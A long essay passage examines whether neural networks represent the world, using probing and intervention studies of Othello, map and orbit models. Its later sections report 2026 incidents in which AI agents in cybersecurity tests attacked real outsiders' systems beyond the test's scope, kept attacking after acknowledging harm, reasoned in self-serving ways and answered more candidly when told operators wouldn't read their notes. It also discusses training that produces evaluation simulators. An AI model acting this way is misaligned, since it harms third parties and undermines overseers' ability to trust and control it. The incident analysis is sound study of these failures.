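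According to Demski, Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's theory is too objective and wants to explain what agents have in common without assuming there is one correct way to represent things. Demski replies that the mathematics of condensation still gives conditions under which one set of latent variables is correct, apart from differences that translation removes. Both can be right, because the set is correct only relative to a choice of given variables.

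Wentworth and Lorell also assume that the agents' predictions agree. Two agents like Emmy, each too small to hold a true model of their world, may make different mistakes and therefore different predictions.

### Neural networks and the Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on one statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and text are like the shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks are recovering more and more of the world that casts them.

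The lists of numbers that two networks use to represent an input aren't directly comparable, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each network treats as similar. To compare a vision model with a language model, they used captioned Wikipedia images. For each image, they found the ten images most similar to it according to the vision model, and the ten captions most similar to its caption according to the language model. The score is the average share of those ten captions that belong to the ten selected images.

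The language models that predicted text best also had the representations most similar to those of vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on a wide range of tasks represented images more similarly to one another than those that performed badly. Huh and colleagues suggested that fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for one, and that larger networks are more likely to learn them. They acknowledged that sensors limit convergence, since touch, for example, can convey a thing's shape but not its colour.

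Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the comparison with far more images. With the original 1,024 images, one vision model and one language model scored 0.135, meaning that 13.5% of neighbours matched. With 15 million images, the score fell to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections.

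The small collection made agreement easy, because if it contains only a few cars, they will be the nearest neighbours of any other car in both models. Among millions of images, the nearest neighbour in the vision model may be a car in the same pose, while in the language model it may be a caption that mentions the same make. When Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow to 1% of the collection, agreement stayed stable. They conclude that the models share broad categories but arrange things differently within them.

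Longer captions didn't remove the difference, and agreement stopped improving once captions reached 100 to 250 words. At that length, vision and language models agreed 83–92% as much as vision models agreed with one another on a measure that mostly reflects broad distinctions, but only 51–58% as much on a measure that ranks every pair of images by similarity. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that the newer ones, though better at reasoning, didn't continue the original trend towards closer agreement with vision.

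These results weaken the Platonic hypothesis more than the argument from agreement. If Dalla Riva is right that selection preserves only the differences that matter for an agent's tasks, a realist shouldn't expect a vision model and a language model to arrange cars in the same order. The argument requires only that both have a category for cars.

A more basic concern is that some of the measured agreement isn't real. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that a network's size can raise its similarity scores by chance. Researchers also tend to compare many pairs of layers and report the highest score, which raises the scores further. After correcting for both effects, Gröger and colleagues found little evidence that networks share an overall geometry, but they did find agreement about which inputs are close neighbours. *What Converges in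 the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that this agreement doesn't extend to how far apart the neighbours are. Koepke and colleagues add that each neighbourhood in these tests covered about 1% of the collection, so even this local agreement was about broad categories.

### What explains the agreement

The agreement that survives could still come from the networks' shared architecture. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that the average similarity between language models fell from 0.864 before training to 0.612 after it. If so, their architecture makes them similar and training drives them apart. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports the opposite, with almost no similarity between untrained models. The two papers used different measures, and Gröger and colleagues found the one behind the 0.864 figure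 unreliable without correction. Architecture therefore can't explain every kind of agreement, but a high similarity score means little without a comparison to untrained networks.

Other experiments also suggest that design matters. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), a model's architecture was a better predictor of which other models it resembled than its developer or the source of its data. Three of the four models grouped together concepts from the same topic, but only one reliably grouped synonyms whose wording hid their similarity. This suggests that much of the likeness between models comes from which words tend to occur together. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) found that models that learned to predict the same environment converged somewhat, but their architecture limited how far.

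Networks can also behave alike while their internal representations differ. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compared pairs of networks that had learned to recognize handwritten digits but had different training histories. In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and came within 0.2 percentage points of each other, yet their internal representations differed. The difference persisted in five pairs that continued training for 50,000 updates. Engineers therefore can't infer from similar accuracy that two networks share the same concepts. This result doesn't contradict Wentworth and Lorell, because their theorem requires matching probabilities and mediating variables, and matching answers guarantee neither.

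When models arrive at the same concepts, shared training data is the hardest explanation to rule out. *Displacement Geometry* concedes that fully independent data is unattainable for today's large models. Its comparisons of vision and language models help, because photographs and sentences have little direct overlap. But the two kinds of data are still related, because people choose what to photograph and what to write about, and often put both on the same web page.

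The data might also contain a pattern that exists only in what people believe. Suppose two language models learn from medieval medical books. Any passage about a patient reveals which of the four humours the doctor thought was dominant, and two passages about the same patient are otherwise independent. The dominant humour is then a natural latent in the text, and both models would probably develop a variable for it, although an excess of black bile never caused any patient's illness. The models would agree because of the doctors' opinions, which exist outside both models.

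*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a similar objection to the Platonic hypothesis. Convergence shows that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures, but it doesn't show that they are converging on reality without an account of what those structures represent. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that language and other kinds of data share a structure, but rejects the claim that this structure is the fundamental level of reality. A realist about doors doesn't need that claim, since doors aren't fundamental either.

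Agreement would be better evidence for the independence claim if the agents had separate sensors. Suppose one robot watches a door and another listens to its hinges, and they nearly always agree about when it opens. A common cause outside both robots is by far the best explanation. But this is the familiar inference from successful prediction, applied to two agents instead of one, and an instrumentalist can resist it in the same way. Natural latents don't strengthen the inference, because Wentworth and Lorell's theorem starts from the agents' shared predictions and assumes nothing about a true environment. It would hold even if the predictions described a pattern with no independent world behind it.

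The theorem is more useful to the aboutness claim. Natural latents offer a less mysterious standard than the naturalness that Lewis relied on and Putnam called spooky. A variable qualifies because any agent that makes the same predictions and has a mediating variable can recover it. An observer choosing between interpretations of a network therefore has a reason to prefer one that uses natural latents. This standard would exclude Lewis's class of one sparrow, some coffee and a left shoe, but it can't distinguish the door from a lamp in another city that is on exactly when the door is open.

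### The door and the inspector's opinion

Features of the world that always occur together are a practical problem in training AI agents to report what they know. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study agents that answer questions about things their developers can't observe. They call an answer truthful if it is correct in the true environment, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's own model. Developers usually can't inspect that model, so they reward answers that an evaluator believes are true.

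Suppose engineers train the door robot to report whether a door is open, and an inspector checks each report on a video screen that shows the door correctly throughout training. Later, someone tapes a photograph of a shut door over the camera while the door is open. An honest robot will report that the door is open, because its own sensor detects that. A robot that has learned to match its reports to the inspector's beliefs will report that the door is shut. Both kinds of robot would have given perfect answers in training, so rewarding those answers could not have favoured the honest one.

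Friedl and colleagues call a system that reports the evaluator's opinion an *evaluation simulator*. They prove that training may produce one even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during it. The proof assumes that the evaluator would make mistakes in some other situation, and that the training method doesn't favour any of the agents that perform optimally in training over the others. If the evaluator does make mistakes during training, and an agent can learn to predict them, every agent that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator.

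Under the theorem's assumptions, feedback on behaviour can't guarantee an honest system, but the theorem doesn't rule one out. Real training methods favour some agents over others that score equally well, and might happen to favour honest ones. Developers could also include what they find inside the network in the feedback, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as future work.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers use the same variables, so it is already clear what a question about the door refers to. Natural latents might help justify this assumption by showing when the robot must have something that translates into the developers' variable. But a translation holds only in situations where the agents' predictions agree. During training, the door's state and the inspector's opinion always match, so any variable that determines one also determines the other. Even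 if a hundred robots with different designs all had such a variable, comparing them would not show whether it stood for the door or the opinion. To find out, an engineer would have to cover the camera, open the door, and check whether the variable matched the door's state or the inspector's opinion.

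## Experiments on what trained networks represent

To tell whether a robot's internal variable follows the door or the inspector's opinion, an engineer first has to find that variable. This is easy in the simple door robot, because the engineer put the counter there. A trained neural network has thousands of internal numbers, called *activations*, that nobody has labelled.

*Probing* is the most common way to find out what these numbers track. A researcher runs many inputs through the network, records the activations, and trains a small separate model, the *probe*, to predict some fact about each input from the activations alone. The researcher then tests the probe on new inputs. A *linear* probe can only multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results. A nonlinear probe can find more, but it may also compute the fact itself from information that the network never combined.

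*Intervention* means changing a network's activations while it runs. If the probe classifies a door as open, the researcher alters the activations until the probe classifies it as shut, then checks whether the network behaves as it would with a shut door.

Intervention gives stronger evidence than probing because it can show that the network's output depends on the information, not just that the network contains it. Suppose the door robot keeps a copy of the counter on a spare memory chip that nothing reads. A probe on the chip would predict the door's state as well as a probe on the counter, but changing the number in the chip wouldn't affect the wheels.

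### A board inside a network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only the list of squares played, with no description of the board, the colours or the rules, and had to predict the next square.

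After training, the network's top choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To rule out memorization, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network only on games that didn't begin with it. That network's top choice was illegal 0.02% of the time on games it hadn't seen.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of squares, only slightly fewer than on an untrained network. The best nonlinear probe misclassified 1.7%, while similar probes on an untrained network misclassified 26%. The comparison with an untrained network matters because the position can be calculated from the list of moves, so a powerful enough probe might do the calculation itself.

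Li and colleagues intervened by altering the network's activations so that the probe's output showed a different state for one square. They compared the network's top choices with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal choices and missed legal ones. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if the network's choices had stayed the same. The average was even lower, 0.06, on boards that no legal game can produce, for which the network can't have memorized the right moves.

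*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) retells the experiment as a story in which you are playing Othello and keep hearing legal moves called out. You then find a grid of two kinds of seeds that matches your board. Moving a seed and hearing different calls would correspond to the intervention.

The linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the network instead represents whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% for the old labels. According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a linear probe succeeds even on a network with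 a single layer.

Nanda and colleagues could also change a disc's owner by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations at each layer. This produced 0.10 errors on average, against 2.72 without the intervention. But the network's representation of the board doesn't fully explain how it chooses moves. In the second half of a game, the network often identifies the legal moves at an earlier layer than a probe can read the full position. Interventions on the board still work at that stage of the game, so Nanda and colleagues suspect that the network uses several methods side by side.

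### Maps of places and dates

Othello is a small world with exact rules, but language models can also be tested on real geography. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) studied Llama-2, a family of language models trained on ordinary text. They gave the models the names of about 40,000 places and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the models' internal activations.

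Each probe's score is its *R²*, the share of the variation in the true values that its predictions account for. Probes of the largest model scored 0.91 for places around the world and 0.86 for places in the United States, but only 0.36 for places in New York City, many of which are obscure. They scored 0.84 for the dates when historical figures died.

Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the probe, rather than the network, might have learned the geography. If the network stored only which country a place is in, a probe trained on coordinates could learn where each country is and put every French town in the middle of France. It would score well although the network contained no map. To test this, they left out one country at a time when training the probe. Their error measure is 0 for perfect predictions and 0.5 for random ones, and it rose from 0.07 to 0.16 for the countries left out. The probe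 usually put these countries in the right direction relative to others, but not in the right place. They regard this as weak evidence that the network itself represents location.

They also found single neurons that respond to location or date. In a smaller Llama-2 model, fixing one "time neuron" at different values changed the model's prediction of the decade in which a song, film or book came out.

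The network's map could be about places even if it repeats errors in the texts. One reason to doubt that it is about places is that researchers had already recovered rough coordinates from how often place names occur together, which might suggest that the map is only about texts. But suppose every article puts a certain village in the wrong valley. The network's map would probably put it there too. A person who had read the same articles would make the same mistake, and we would say that the person was wrong about the village.

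### The shape of Bayesian belief

The Othello network receives every move, which is enough information to determine the board. The door robot has a harder task because it has to infer the door's state from unreliable readings. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) studies networks with a task similar to the robot's.

One example process repeats three steps forever, producing a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. An observer who knows this but starts at an unknown point can use Bayes's rule to work out which step comes next.

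| Digits seen so far | Next step is the fixed 0 | Next step is the fixed 1 | Next step is the random digit | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 50% |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 67% |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 50% |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |

In the last two rows, the observer assigns the same probabilities to the next digit but has different beliefs. After "0, 1", it is certain that a random digit comes next, followed by a 0. After "1, 0", it knows that a fixed digit comes next but not which one.

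For their main experiment, Shai and colleagues used another process with three hidden states. A belief about three states can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. The beliefs that Bayes's rule produces for this process form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. They trained a transformer to predict the process's next symbol, then used linear regression to look for the beliefs in its 64 final activations. They found a two-dimensional slice in which the points formed nearly the same fractal.

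The pattern also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, so it can't produce the fractal from just any activations.

In another process, many of the 36 possible beliefs give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the network's states matched distances between beliefs (R² of 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-symbol predictions (0.31). The network therefore distinguished beliefs that differed only in their predictions for later symbols.

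Linear regression also narrows the choice of interpretation. Virgo and colleagues showed that an observer can consistently read the door robot's counter as many different degrees of belief, depending on how accurate the observer takes the sensor to be. No straight-line formula converts the beliefs for an 80% accurate sensor into those for a 60% accurate one, so a linear regression on a single activation could match only one of them exactly. But Shai and colleagues chose to look for the hidden states of a process they had programmed. If two processes produce the same symbols with the same probabilities, as the two models of the lock do, training on either one gives the same network. Regression is also a form of probing, so the fractal alone doesn't show that the network uses these beliefs to make its predictions.

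### Taxi routes and impossible streets

Making legal moves is weaker evidence of a world model than it seems. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions without keeping any record of the board.

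Stricter tests have been proposed for worlds with a finite number of states and definite rules. If two series of moves lead to the same state, a network should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, it should allow at least one continuation after one series that it rejects after the other.

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to networks trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, such as "north, east, east". Some networks learned from shortest routes, some from routes that were shortest under varying traffic, and some from random wandering. The last two columns of the table give scores from 0 to 1.

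| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds the intersection | Treats the same state alike | Tells different states apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest in varying traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The figures for legal turns are rounded, and no network was perfect. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of trips it hadn't seen. It had learned the map by the older measures, but it usually failed to treat two routes to the same place alike.

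Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that the random-route network's directions implied. The map contained streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. When they added random errors to correct directions at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan's real street map, so occasional random errors can't explain the strange streets.

The faults mattered when the researchers forced the networks to take detours. Detours at only 1% of turns reduced the shortest-route network's share of valid routes from 99% to about two thirds. The random-route network still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were random detours.

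A network can therefore have an incoherent map and still handle surprises well. The random-route network failed the first test about half the time, but its training data included what happens after almost any turn, whereas shortest routes include no examples of recovering from a wrong turn. Othello networks followed the same pattern: one trained on random games did well on both tests, while one trained on championship games did badly, although older measures had shown little difference between them.

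### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*

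In one experiment, researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the gravitational force on each planet, reasoning that a network that already used Newton's law should learn this easily. Its force predictions were poor. A program that searched for a formula to describe them found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. A simpler model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the law every time.

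The task may explain part of the failure. In Newton's theory, a light planet's path around a heavy sun hardly depends on the planet's mass, but the force on the planet is proportional to that mass, so positions alone reveal the planet's acceleration but very little about the force. The task can't explain all of the failure, because positions also reveal the planet's distance from the sun, which three of the five formulas leave out. The formulas are better evidence that the network had no law of force than that it had five, because a search program will return some formula even when the predictions follow no law.

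Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the problem to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a separate word, so the network started with no information about which intervals were neighbours. Even after training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from these words with an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

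They also varied how many past positions the network could use. Newton's law needs only two, because the last two positions give the planet's speed and direction, and the force determines how that motion will change. A network limited to two positions represented the force almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999. A network with 100 positions represented the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). It also made better long-range predictions, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

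These results show that a transformer can learn to represent the force, but they don't overturn the earlier results. Liu and colleagues gave all their simulated suns the same mass, and the planets' masses had no effect, so the force depended only on position. Liu and colleagues also used probes, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested what the network did with a new task. A probe might recover several descriptions of the same orbit without showing which one the network uses.

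A network can also represent the planets without finding Newton's law. An ellipse is a true description of a simple orbit, and a network that represents it can be right or wrong about where a planet will go. But we can't expect that network to help with a problem that Kepler's laws don't cover.

### When to call a state a belief

On some theories, researchers don't need probes to find out what a system believes. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes agents in a simulated town whose observations and plans are stored in plain English. One agent, whose goals included a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident and asked what activities they wanted. This may be enough for the agent to have beliefs according to interpretationists, or to anyone who thinks having beliefs is just being disposed to act in certain ways. But many philosophers think beliefs are particular states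 inside the believer.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) looks for belief representations in language models because researchers can inspect a model's activations much more easily than a person's brain. It proposes four conditions for such representations, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

- *Accuracy*: the state should usually be right about things the model had a good chance to learn.
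- *Coherence*: rewording a sentence shouldn't change the belief, and adding "not" should reverse it.
- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading the state should work for different subjects.
- *Use*: the model should rely on the state to produce its output.

A probe's accuracy isn't enough to show that it detects truth, because other properties correlate with truth. A probe trained on well-known facts might detect what most people believe, or what is easy to check online. Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that other researchers had trained on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added sentences containing "not", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Coherence isn't enough either, since the beliefs of a character in a consistent novel are also coherent.

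The conditions are meant for sentences, but they can be adapted to the Othello network. It is very accurate, with 99.6% of squares correct. Two orders of play that reach the same position are like two wordings of one sentence. The network trained on random games usually treats them alike, so it is fairly coherent, unlike the network trained on championship games.

Whether the network's code is uniform depends on the labels. One code works throughout the game if the labels are "mine" and "yours", but if they are "black" and "white", the code's meaning reverses every turn, which Herrmann and Levinstein would count as two different codes.

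The interventions are good evidence that the network uses its representation of the board to choose moves, but it may not use it for anything else. In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained Othello networks on a few examples, and checked whether they gave the same label to different games that had reached the same board. A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70, about the same as an untrained one. It tended to group boards that had the same legal moves. This result doesn't contradict the interventions, because the test measures how a network learns a new task. But a person who knew the position could use that knowledge to answer many questions besides which move to make.

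### From tracking a board to being about one

The Othello network therefore has a state that is belief-like in several respects. Herrmann and Levinstein set aside the question of what such a state refers to, and the experiments can't settle it either. Li and colleagues knew the position after every move because their program generated the games. Their description includes both the board and the network, as a modelled agent, so a match between the network's state and the board shows that the network tracks the board as they describe it.

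On a teleosemantic account, the activations could be about the board as well as track it, because training strengthened them for helping to predict legal moves, which depend on the board. If so, an intervention that changes a disc's owner makes the network misrepresent the game. But, as with the frog, it is unclear what the states are about. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to report the whole board, it often got some discs wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. These are mistakes if the network's states are about the discs, but not if they are about which moves are legal.

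Othello also contains a small version of Putnam's shuffle. Turning the board halfway round swaps every square with its opposite, so A4 becomes H5, but the starting position looks the same and every legal game becomes another legal game. If Li and colleagues had swapped the labels in this way before generating their random games, the possible games and their probabilities would have been the same. No pattern in the training data could therefore show whether the network's word "A4" referred to A4 or to H5. If the word refers to any square, it refers to A4, because the program that produced the games used it for that square.

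## Agents that misjudged whether their surroundings were real

In 2026 several AI agents misdescribed the surroundings they were acting in. Nobody had planned these mistakes, whereas researchers had deliberately altered the Othello networks' representation of the board. The agents' mistakes are evidence on whether an agent can have a false belief about the world it acts on.

The agents were Claude models, made by Anthropic, taking cybersecurity tests in which each had to find a secret piece of data in a fictional scenario. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error let them reach the real internet. Anthropic found four incidents in which models then gained unauthorized access to outsiders' systems, and its September 2026 assessment examines three of them closely.

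Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet it had reached was simulated. An unreleased research model ran checks, decided the internet was a sealed replica, and attacked outsiders' systems, which it mistook for other contestants' targets. It stopped when it recognized the name of a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 saw that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

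Mythos 5 also attacked outsiders in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case it targeted a stranger's software project. In reasoning quoted in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent judged that the website hosting the project was probably "genuinely real", but it still treated the developers as part of the test.

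The models said that their targets were part of the exercise, but the targets were not. The models were mistaken whether or not Chalmers is right that simulated things can be real.

There are few cases, and most of the information about them comes from Anthropic, which made the models, and AISI, which ran the tests. AI models also did much of the work of classifying what the agents wrote. Anthropic and AISI have agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, access to the records.

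### Three readings

In July, Anthropic said that the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew this explanation because it had relied only on the models' stated beliefs. AISI's researchers were at first unsure how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

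Suppose an agent writes "this website is simulated" about a real website. There are at least three ways to understand it.

- *False belief*: the sentence expresses a belief about the actual website, and the belief is wrong.
- *Fiction*: the agent is working within an imagined scenario in which the website is simulated. Its belief about the scenario is true, just as it is true that Sherlock Holmes is a detective in the stories.
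- *Empty words*: the sentence is the kind of thing people write in such situations, but there is no belief behind it and it doesn't guide what the agent does.

| Reading | If the evidence about the website changes | If the wording of questions or instructions changes |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | Statements and actions both change | Answers stay much the same |
| Fiction | The agent works the evidence into the story, and acts differently only if the rules of the exercise change | Answers depend on whether the question is about the story or the world outside it |
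| Empty words | Statements may change, but actions don't follow them | Answers follow the wording |

The predictions about actions assume that the agent would rather not harm real people. An agent that knew its targets were real and didn't care would attack them whatever the evidence, without having any false belief.

### Changing the evidence

Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the record of its run and edited what it had just seen. When they added more signs of the real internet just before it committed to its most harmful plan, the share of replays in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside the test about 45% of the time with or without the added signs. This is what one would expect if its statements about whether the target was real were empty words, although indifference to harm would produce the same result.

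A blunter edit, which added a line saying that a machine was on the public internet and was not a replica, worked better. Mythos 5 never continued with its original plan after reading that line, and in 22% of these replays it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan instead. It would have no reason to do so unless the difference between real and simulated mattered to it, which counts against the view that its talk of that difference is empty.

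An observer could say that Mythos 5 was nearly certain the internet was simulated and needed overwhelming evidence to change its mind, or that it had doubts all along but cared too little about harm to stop unless it was certain the internet was real. Its behaviour fits both descriptions, as does that of the door robot that drove forward when its counter reached 2.

The research model's reasoning clearly affected its actions. Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it had recognized the real company, and it backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of replays, so its good behaviour in the original run may have been luck. It never backed off when a fictitious company's name replaced the real one. The researchers then wrote the beginning of the model's reasoning for it. The model always backed off when this opening said that the situation was real, never when it said that the situation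 was simulated, and 14% of the time when it was neutral.

Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of replays. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference, which is unsurprising because the model already described the company as real. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. If Opus 4.7 had a false belief, it was about permission. The fiction reading also explains these results, because on that reading the notice and the instruction changed the rules of the exercise.

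### Telling the model that its target was a real person

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the AISI incident in a simulation with no internet access. Long runs produce more text than a model can process at once, so software periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary. The researchers edited this summary just before the attack, adding as many as 16 statements or clues that the developer was a real person unrelated to the test. The rate of attacks didn't fall, and with all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued attacking in every replay.

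Its answers did change. After about four additions, it usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the summary also had a section telling it not to attack, on top of the 16 additions, the attacks fell to 3 in 25 replays. The fiction reading predicts that an order would achieve this when facts about the developer had not.

The false-belief reading does not easily explain these results, because a model that says its attack would harm a real person is not expressing the belief that the person is simulated. A defender of the reading could reply that the model's answers and actions depend on different internal states, as with the robot that has one door counter controlling its wheels and another controlling its warning light. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly suggest that training in good conduct may carry over better to direct questions than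 to long, difficult tasks.

The result also depends on which question the researchers asked. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said that attacking would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. The situation also did not force any model to attack. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that in Anthropic's own replays from one point in the record, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time and three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time.

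Anthropic found that wording had further effects in the incident it had examined in September. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, in 56% of cases it went back to saying that everything was certainly simulated, and in only 7% it stopped or cut back.

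These shifts suggest that the model didn't believe what it said, but they are also consistent with the model having persuaded itself. Anthropic and AISI both lean towards the second explanation, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning and AISI calls motivated reasoning. People also come to believe things because they are convenient, and these still count as beliefs.

If Mythos 5 had such a belief, it was unstable. Soon after the model chose its plan, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of answers. That share fell to almost zero over the run, then jumped to about 40% when the software condensed the model's history for the second time, although nothing outside had changed. This instability doesn't rule out belief, because an agent that keeps its memory as text can change its beliefs when the text changes. But by Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions, the state meets the coherence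 condition poorly and the use condition unevenly.

Anthropic also applied tools that translate a network's activations into words. At 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, one tool's output described them as real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because its output can include fabrications. Like a probe, the tool also only reads the activations.

The replays really were simulations, which complicates all of them. If Mythos 5 said during a replay that the developer was simulated, it was right, although the same statement had been false in the original run. The model in the two runs was like the two identical robots in front of different doors. A replay can show what makes a model say something or act on it, but whether the model is right depends on its surroundings.

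### Whether the mistake was reasonable

Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results from the original run one at a time, without their context. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly said so at only 1% of its steps. Part of this difference is justified, because the copies hadn't been told, as Mythos 5 had, that there was no internet access.

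A model may also have good reason to expect a simulation at first. Anthropic says that many of its training environments are simulated, which may bias models towards concluding that they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain. Suppose an agent starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that its surroundings are simulated, then sees five independent signs, each four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Together the signs reduce the odds by a factor of 1,024, to about even. An agent with a strong initial expectation can therefore be excused for a mistake at the start, but not after a long series of such signs.

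The research model's replica hypothesis is harder to refute. A perfect replica would produce the same results as the internet, so no observation would count against it, just as no series of readings could distinguish the two models of the lock. The hypothesis therefore has to be judged by how plausible it is before any observations, and test designers have little reason to copy the whole internet.

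Mythos 5 also made simpler errors. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the developer was real, all of which supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the developer was not human, although many human developers use such assistants. In 12%, it took the date, 2026, as a sign of fakery, although it was released in June of that year.

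Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured conclusions that let a model finish its task, whether or not the evidence supported them. On a teleosemantic theory, a state that training strengthened because it helped the model finish would not have the function of tracking whether the surroundings are real, so it could not misrepresent them. The suspicion is far from confirmed. Anthropic found mild forms of biased reasoning during training, but they didn't become more common over time.

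### How often models say they are being tested

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated security scenarios and counted what the models wrote about their situation.

| What the model wrote or answered | Model | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The results of its actions were fabricated | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 89% of runs |
| The same | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 24% of runs |
| The same | Each of the other six | Under 10% of runs |
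| The task might be a test of its conduct, unprompted | Mythos 5 | 2% of runs |
| The task was at least partly such a test, when asked its purpose | Mythos 5 | 45% of answers |

All these statements were true, but similar ones can be false. OpenAI has reported that in 0.76% of internal deployment traffic, where a model was supposed to be doing real work, it seemed to believe it was in a simulation. A model's claim to be in a simulation is therefore weak evidence that it is in one.

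The figures don't measure belief directly. The gap between 2% and 45% could mean that Mythos 5 had suspicions it didn't write down, or that it became suspicious only when asked. In many runs, an internet service was also described as real at one point and simulated at another.

In Anthropic's simulated version of the incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. In every one of those runs, it had described the whole environment or the people in it as fake. That doesn't show that the model attacked because it believed nobody was real, since it may have made the claim because it was already going to attack.

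### Acting out a fiction

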